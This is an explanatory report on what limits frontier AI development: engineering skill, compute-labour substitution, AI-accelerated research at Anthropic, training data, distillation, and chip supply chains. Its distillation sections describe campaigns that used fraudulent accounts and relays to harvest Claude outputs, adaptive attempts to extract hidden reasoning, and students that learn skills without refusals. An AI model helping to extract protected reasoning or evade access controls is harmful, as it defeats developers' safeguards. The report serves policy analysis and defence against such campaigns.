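However, published code does not guarantee a correct run. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues checked 13 combinations of recent open-weight models and open training frameworks, all from well-known developers, and found 61 faults. The software gave no warning for 32 of them, so a team that downloaded one of these combinations could have trained its model incorrectly without noticing. The checks covered training set-ups of at most 128 chips, far smaller than a frontier run.

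Judgement is harder to publish. An engineer who has seen many loss spikes has a better idea which ones will pass, and one who has scaled up before knows which small experiments to trust. Few people get much practice, because a company does only a few big pre-training runs a year, and improvements have to be ready in time for them, according to Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Post-training can improve continuously and costs less, so it is much easier for companies behind the frontier to take up, though still very hard.

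Companies also keep knowledge secret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how fast the company's research was speeding up. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right that the information would have this effect, published reports leave out some of what developers trying to catch up would most like to know.

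People who change jobs can still take such knowledge with them. Epoch AI lists gossip and job changes among the ways that smaller developers learn from the leaders, though researchers and ideas also move in the other direction. Governments can restrict some of this. The US deemed-export rule treats an employer that shares controlled technology with a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI companies adopt the access plans that defence contractors use to comply. These plans limit what employees can see in future but don't affect what they already know.

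### How many people have the skill, and where they work

Author lists are the best public substitute for a count of experienced staff. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. According to the study's summary, only 24% had any US ties, and 63% of those had spent just one year in the country. More than half had never left China to study or work. The 31 people in the company's "key team" averaged over 1,500 citations, which contradicts the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with unknown beginners.

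Johnston and Zegart repeated the analysis in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution, with two more papers and 356 researchers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145, or 53.5%, had worked only at Chinese institutions. This group included ten of the 31 researchers named on all seven papers. Another 80 had been affiliated with a US institution, and on average they were the most cited. So DeepSeek has benefited from American training, though most of its researchers have done this work without it.

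These figures are an imperfect measure of engineering skill, because author lists include people who prepared data or wrote theory but never kept a cluster running, and citations measure research influence. The sample is also a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers return from the United States. Among DeepSeek contributors who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China, but that is expected in a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China can still have enough researchers for a leading developer even if many stay abroad.

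Pay suggests that skilled people are scarce, and that the American companies can outbid others for them. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000, about half as much even after adjusting for living costs. The American companies pay far more for the best-known researchers and often poach them from each other, and Meta hired heavily for its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Companies that can pay this much can gain experienced people quickly, but hiring them from rivals doesn't increase the total supply.

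Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, shows how fast a newcomer can learn to train large models. It founded its model team in 2023 and released its first model about two years later, in late 2025, according to Reuters. In 2026, about three years after founding the team, it released LongCat-2.0, which it says it trained on 50,000 Chinese chips. The software for these chips is less mature than Nvidia's.

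That makes three years a reasonable estimate for a rich company in a country with many AI engineers. Meituan could hire people who had learned the work elsewhere and build on published research. A company in a country without such a labour market might take much longer. Meituan also says that LongCat-2.0 matched leading American models only on some coding and agent benchmarks, so its experience shows how long it takes to learn large-scale training but not to reach the frontier. Still, the skill is not a durable barrier, since a delivery company acquired it in three years.

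### Whether skill can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and researchers substitute for each other. They used a standard economic model in which a company's research effort depends on both:

Research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, a company with plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on progress, however much the company has of the other. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose its inputs so that:

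ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how far companies shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes. When wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, these companies used about 28% more compute per employee. But researchers often need to test an idea on a model close to the size of the largest ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced compute with the number of such experiments a company could run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The economic model does not allow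 negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that experiments and researchers cannot replace each other at all.

The two versions give different results because a single operation became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, while models grew so fast that an experiment near full size became more expensive. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This looks like substitution if compute is measured in operations, because companies were buying more of something that had become cheap. But if it is measured in experiments, they kept buying something that was getting more expensive, as if they could not do without it.

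The data cannot show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The exact fraction does not matter if it stayed the same, but it may well have changed over ten years. Even its present level is unclear, since Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that everything other than final runs used about nine times as much compute as the final runs did.

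Other evidence suggests that skill replaces some compute, especially for companies following another's lead. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek had good engineers, but it also knew from o1 that the approach worked. Epoch AI doubts that talent alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because the companies with the most chips also employ excellent researchers and can test more of their ideas. A shortage of chips pushes a team to take risks on more efficient methods, but OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations with plenty of compute.

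*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training. The compute needed to develop the more demanding ones has doubled each year. If that continues, even good engineers with a fixed stock of chips will be able to test a shrinking share of new ideas at the scale those ideas require.

### When AI does the engineering

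All these estimates are based on human labour, but AI agents are starting to do some of it. At Amazon, an AI coding agent now runs the checks that Wen and colleagues describe. It decides which tests to run, looks for the cause of a failure and proposes a fix. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer approves the plan and confirms the result. This work used to take experienced engineers many hours.

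METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed outside evidence on how much help from AI speeds up research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staff, compute and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

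The conclusion is stronger than the public evidence supports, because Anthropic removed some material. The main published measure is a combined benchmark score, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

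*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. Had they provided half of earlier progress, they would now have to improve three times as fast.
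2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays the same, tripling the pace takes 3², or nine, times the labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

With allowance for uncertainty, Cotra arrives at a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve.

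Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with much more research labour would also buy more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Ten times the labour alone would make progress about 3.5 times faster, and ten times the research compute as well would make it ten times faster. After accounting for the extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. On this view, limits on research compute would slow AI progress even after AI had taken over most of the labour.

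The argument that compute can widen a lead follows from this. Whitfill and Wu's model puts the number of AI researchers a company can run at:

efficiency of its algorithms × compute for running models ÷ compute per AI researcher

A developer with ten times the compute can run ten times as many experiments. Until now, a team short of chips could try to compensate with better people. If AI does most of the research, the developer with more chips will also have more researchers. Those researchers may also be better, since that developer can use its newest model internally before anyone else can. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes how Anthropic and others use this argument to call for tighter export controls while the United States has a large lead in compute.

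There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. If experiments and labour are complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, extra AI researchers soon run out of chips to test their ideas on. The leader would still run more experiments than its rivals, but AI labour would add little to that lead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI could replace human researchers, explicitly leaves out this possible bottleneck. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that METR reported no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but that Anthropic removed much of the analysis on that point.

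Newcomers can use the same tools. A coding agent that finds a faulty setting or adapts a kernel to a different chip helps most when nobody on the team has done it before. These tasks have answers that a computer can check, and METR's evidence of acceleration comes from such tasks. An AI agent could therefore help the next company take less than the three years Meituan needed. It would do less for a newcomer that needs original ideas to overtake the leaders. A company that relies on a rival's model can also lose access to it.

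The 1.4 figure does not show who gains more. It might mean that Anthropic is getting further ahead of other developers, but METR also considers it possible that Anthropic's older models scored too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

Control through hardware therefore constrains inexperienced teams more than skilled ones. A country that obtains chips but has few experienced engineers will lose part of the chips' value to faults and failed runs. A team like DeepSeek's gets more from each chip, so a restriction holds it back less than its shortage of chips would suggest. AI tools should make inexperience less of a handicap. They could also reduce skilled teams' advantage, which would make the number of chips matter more.

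## Where training data comes from, and learning from other companies' models

A developer needs training data as well as chips and good engineers. Pre-training requires text and code, while post-training requires worked solutions, practice tasks and ways to grade them. Developers download much of this from the web. They also buy data, generate it with their own models, and sometimes take it from a competitor's model.

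### From web pages to a training mixture

Nvidia released data and a training recipe along with *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which makes that model a useful example of how developers prepare pre-training data:

1. Developers collect raw material. Nvidia uses web crawls, PDF files, Wikipedia, academic and legal texts, and code from GitHub. For this model it added 173 billion tokens of code, with a cut-off date of 30 September 2025.
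2. They extract the text. Software strips out menus and page formatting. PDFs are harder, so some developers train a small model just to turn them into clean text.
3. They remove duplicates, because the same text turns up on many sites and training on it repeatedly wastes chip time.
4. They filter for quality, usually with a small model that scores each page. Nvidia keeps web text in three grades, from medium to high.
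5. They choose a mixture. Nvidia has 19 categories of data. For the first 15 trillion tokens it favoured variety, and about 49% came from web pages or synthetic text based on them.
6. They finish on selected data. For the last 5 trillion tokens Nvidia favoured quality. It cut the web share to about 38% and gave more weight to the better PDFs.

Steps 3 and 4 remove most of a raw web crawl. Even so, web text and its synthetic versions made up about 9.3 trillion of the model's 20 trillion tokens.

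Anyone can download most of these sources, and both Nvidia and the K2-Horizon team give away data they have already cleaned. Developers still need experiments to decide how much of each source to use. In one, Nvidia trained a small model, with 3 billion active parameters, on another 100 billion tokens. Adding new legal data raised its average score on more than 100 legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. The extra training took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule, or roughly 70 H100 chip-days at 30% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour that costs about $3,400, so even a developer with a modest budget can run many such tests.

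### Synthetic text, practice tasks and expert work

Nvidia used open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba to write much of its new data, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases. It also generated questions and answers modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks. In a test, adding these raised the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. The average coding score rose from 73.2 to 75.1, and the mathematics score hardly changed. The new questions resemble those in the benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

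Generating text takes chips, at about two operations per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes. The Qwen model behind most of Nvidia's legal data has 22 billion active parameters. If it read a trillion tokens and rewrote them at the same length, the computation would be:

2 × (22 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.8 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1.3% of the compute for Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training, though the share of chip time would be higher because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. Filtering can take more compute, since a filter has to process the text it rejects as well as the text it keeps. Passing all 20 trillion tokens of Nvidia's mixture through the same Qwen model once would take 13% of the pre-training compute, and the raw crawl is many times larger. Developers therefore filter with simple rules and tiny models first, and use large models only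 on what is left.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a computer can check. A program can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run tests on code the model has written. For longer tasks, developers build simulated software environments, which typically contain a copy of a codebase, the tools a programmer would use, and tests that check whether the model completed the task.

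The compute this takes depends heavily on the length of the tasks. Suppose a model with 55 billion active parameters, like Nvidia's, makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, generating all the attempts takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. If each takes 10 million tokens, which is possible for long agent tasks, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁴, more than a quarter of the compute for pre-training the model.

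People also have to build the environments and write solutions to problems that a program cannot grade. American developers buy this work from companies like Mechanize and Scale AI. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the equivalent Chinese industry as relatively underdeveloped.

Records of real work are another source. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, used records of AI agents doing software and office tasks. Their team, which includes researchers from the Chinese company Tencent, removed sensitive details, discarded poor attempts and turned the remaining records into questions, such as what a file contained after a certain edit. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of this material and 30 billion tokens of ordinary text, then fine-tuned it. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the extra stage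 raised the score on one test of long documents from 55.9 to 63.8 and on another from 29.3 to 31.9, but lowered the score on a test of long mathematics problems from 7.4 to 6.7. Training a model of this size on 40 billion tokens takes only about 130 H100 chip-days, so the records were scarcer than the computing power.

Developers rarely disclose what they pay publishers, contractors and suppliers of environments. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. That figure includes the cost of generating synthetic data, along with all the company's experiments.

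Data is therefore only partly a barrier separate from chips. Web text is open to everyone, and a developer with enough chips and a good model can generate much of the rest. Expert work, licences and user records depend on money, contracts and customers, which chip controls do not directly affect. Chinese developers have plenty of potential users. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June. Their weaker supply of expert work is a more plausible handicap, and it gives Chinese companies a reason to seek good answers elsewhere.

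### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as debugging code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

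The developer often adds reinforcement learning afterwards. It can also use the teacher model to clean its training data or grade the student's attempts. CNAS points out that grading needs a strong model when no simple test exists, as when converting a whole codebase to another programming language.

Distillation is common. Nvidia trained more than ten specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, then used them to guide the main model's own attempts token by token. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's recent models also owe much to Chinese open-weight models. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly." It can be hard to say what counts as distillation. A developer might use GPT to train a small model that converts PDFs, then train a new model on the converted text. Interconnects asks whether the new model is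 distilled from GPT.

The most valuable output is the teacher's reasoning, the working it writes out before giving an answer. OpenAI shows users only a summary. In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, the company describes an experiment to find out how much this matters. Researchers trained two copies of the same student on coding and defensive security tasks done by a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra. One copy learned from reasoning summaries and the other from the full reasoning. Both then had a little reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the scores in per cent on two cybersecurity tests, with the largest allowance of reasoning:

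| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Training on full reasoning helped, but the student trained only on summaries still reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. When both had to answer with much less reasoning, the one trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, at 18.0% against 13.6%. These scores compare two distilled students, so they do not measure how much either gained from distillation as a whole.

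The owner of a teacher model can also make the model's answers less useful to copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* describes a method that slightly changes which words the teacher chooses. A student trained on the altered answers reached about 45% accuracy on mathematics problems instead of 62%, with the teacher's own accuracy held at 80%. The altered answers looked mostly reasonable, with a few odd fragments that a copier might learn to filter out.

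Safeguards transfer less reliably than skills. A student model can learn to find software flaws from a teacher model's examples without learning when to refuse. Broader abilities may also transfer less well. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and coding skills are easier to extract, or because Chinese developers care more about them.

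### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regarded such activity as a breach of their terms of service. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*.

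Anthropic's figures grew a great deal over the summer. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese organisations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Organisation | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
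|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with DeepSeek R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. It says the difference is "orders of magnitude" even after dividing the total among three companies, but an equal third would be 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, or about one order of magnitude. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long on average, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, which would be enough for a substantial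 part of pre-training.

Some of the traffic came from real customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's own. *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek did the same with selected requests from programmers, and both companies kept the exchanges for training. This gave them realistic prompts as well as good answers, and their customers' requests were processed on Anthropic's chips.

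OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a separate campaign in which more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI blocked a wider group of over 15,000 users and attributed its core to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this attribution.

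The US government went further than the companies. In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the "core" of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They say this is "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

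Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI and Anthropic released all three after that period, and R1 came out in early 2025, so these models could have contributed only to later versions. The volume of traffic also does not show that distillation was central to any company's strategy, since that depends on what the company could have done without it.

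China's Ministry of Commerce defended the accused companies, calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use. Interconnects agrees that the method is standard but objects to the use of false identities and attempts to extract hidden reasoning, neither of which the ministry addressed.

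### The limits announced in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%. In November, the company clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required approval for services that resell direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Its new usage policy prohibits customers from using its models to write, grade or select training data for a competing model, even if someone else does the training.

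OpenAI also changed its models and software. In company tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for the current question fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Six models made the attempts, adapting to the replies they received. People with more time and money may succeed more often.

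These defences protect reasoning better than answers, which paying customers have to be able to read. OpenAI's experiment suggests that a student model can still learn a good deal from answers and summaries. Coverage is also uneven because many customers reach American models through cloud companies, and CNAS points out that Amazon promises not to share users' prompts or the models' answers with the developers. A distiller who spreads requests across several providers may therefore look like an ordinary customer to each of them.

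Measures to block distillation also affect ordinary customers. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's software now discards later reasoning if a customer's program alters an earlier part of the conversation, which can make answers slower, more expensive and sometimes worse. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

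### How far distillation weakens control through hardware

Distillation still leaves a developer with most of the computing needed to train a model. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, writing 400 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the 10²⁵-FLOP run in the earlier example. Training that example's model on these tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or just over 1% of the run, and the student's developer still has to do the rest. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites Anthropic's view that distillation at scale requires substantial compute, so export controls still restrict those who do it.

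Distillation can replace part of the exploration on which developers spend most of their research compute, because a good answer from a teacher model already contains the results of that search. Buying the answers costs little by comparison. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, and resellers charge Chinese customers a fraction of the official price.

Once a Chinese company has released a distilled model with open weights, other developers can train their own models on its outputs without an account at any American company. Later restrictions can't undo the release.

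No outsider has measured the overall effect of distillation. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Nobody outside the companies has the data to do this, and runs of that size cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The most useful estimate is informal and second-hand, and it comes from people with a direct interest in the answer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek researchers discussed the question internally in October. They put the American lead at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. That would make distillation worth roughly three to six months, which is valuable to a follower but far from all of its ability to compete.

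The timing of model releases in 2027 will provide only a rough test. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that Moonshot may take a year or more between major models instead of six months. But new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month as OpenAI's rules, so it would be hard to attribute a delay to either measure alone.

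A company that distils another company's model depends on that company. It cannot distil a model before that model exists, and the owner can refuse it service or keep the best models for internal use. A company that always relies on distillation will therefore tend to stay behind the owner. MiniMax seems to have felt this pressure. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

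A student model tends to remain weaker than its teachers, but it can overtake them by learning from several and then improving through reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. In OpenAI's experiment, light reinforcement learning raised the weaker student's score on SEC-bench Pro from 1.5% to 30.6%. Overtaking the teachers this way requires many practice tasks and enough chips for long attempts, so a shortage of hardware matters more as a developer approaches the frontier.

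Cutting off access could also backfire. Interconnects cites an argument by the investor and writer Kevin Xu that companies that rely on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Without distillation, they would fall behind at first, but they would have to learn those techniques. DeepSeek's original work suggests that at least some of them could.

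## Who can make advanced AI chips, and whether China can replace them

A developer that loses access to a rival's model can still train its own if it has enough chips. No country makes those chips alone. Their production depends on companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. China is trying to do every step itself, and how long control over chips can last depends largely on its progress.

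### From design to finished server

| Step | Leading company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Over 90% of data-centre graphics chips in early 2024 |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Large majority of the most advanced AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 50% of world revenue in the second quarter of 2026 |
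| Packaging | TSMC | Packages most leading AI chips |
| Server assembly | Foxconn (Taiwan) | Largest of several competing assemblers |

Design is the easiest step to enter. Google, Amazon and AMD all have their own AI chips, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a crowded field in China too. Nvidia's software is harder to copy than its designs. Engineers have been refining CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming chips, for more than fifteen years. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, started on its equivalent over a decade after Nvidia did. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers find Huawei's platform unstable and poorly documented.

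A factory then builds the design on wafers, which are discs of silicon with room for dozens or hundreds of copies. It prints a pattern with light, etches it, adds new material and repeats this for dozens of layers. Each copy is called a die, and one small defect can ruin it. The yield, or share of dies that work, therefore falls steeply with their size:

Yield ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

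AI chips need large dies, which are more likely to contain a defect, so an immature manufacturing process lowers their yield (the share that work) the most. If 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 mm² work, only 35% of 400 mm² dies and 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same density of defects. Blablová and Rahman put yields at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, below 50% for its 7-nanometre generation, compared with 90% at TSMC.

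High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked and joined by vertical connections. It sits beside the processor and feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory can. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), Samsung has 33% of this market and the American company Micron 18%. HBM is hard to make because failures compound as layers are added. If a stack of eight works only when every layer does, a 96% success rate per layer gives a yield of 72%, while 84% gives only 25%.

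The packager mounts processor dies and memory on an interposer, usually a sheet of silicon with thousands of fine wires. Lithography machines can print a die of at most about 850 mm², so designers put several dies side by side to get a faster chip. TSMC's packages can cover 5.5 times that area in 2026 and should cover 14 times by 2028, according to Epoch AI. A packaging mistake wastes all the good dies and memory in the package. China is better placed in packaging than in fabrication, because companies such as JCET have packaged chips for decades.

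Finally, assemblers fit the packages into servers and racks with switches, power supplies and cooling. More companies can do this, though even Nvidia had trouble making its 72-chip racks.

### Why extreme ultraviolet light matters

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

Line width ≈ 0.3 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of up to 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and typically a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives lines about 12 nanometres wide. The "7-nanometre" label names a generation of technology rather than a measurement, and the finest wires on such a chip are about 20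 nanometres wide.

A factory can still print such wires with DUV by splitting a dense pattern into several sparser ones and printing them one after another, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes machine time and has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. If 30 additional steps each ruined 1% of the dies, the factory would lose about a quarter of its output. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, note that one of ASML's DUV models, the NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometre chips and probably better ones if someone subsidises the cost. China could still buy that model when they wrote. China can therefore make AI chips despite the ban on EUV machines, but the ban makes each chip more expensive and limits how good they can get.

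EUV machines are extremely hard to copy. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off nearly perfect mirrors. ASML produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. A laboratory in Shenzhen reportedly had a prototype by late 2025 that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. A factory needs a machine that can make chips all day with very few defects. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

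### Why Google's chips depend on the same factories

A developer can train frontier models without Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips, called TPUs. Google connects up to 9,216 of its recent Ironwood TPUs in one system and has its own software for them.

But Google only designs TPUs. TSMC makes them, and their HBM comes from the same few suppliers that Nvidia uses. Amazon's and AMD's AI chips depend on these companies too. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, which would leave 48% for all other designers. Memory is so scarce that even Nvidia plans to put less of it in its 2027 flagship than it had intended.

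A company that switches to TPUs no longer depends on Nvidia, but the switch adds little to the number of AI chips the world can make.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a detailed model of Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The model works backwards from the memory available:

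| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the rated speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and its 910C has about three quarters. Huawei's output of the two chips this year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's average chip this year is almost four times as fast as an H100, so its output is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4% of the total computing power. At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, that figure would be 6%. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, has more computing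 power than all the chips Huawei will make this year.

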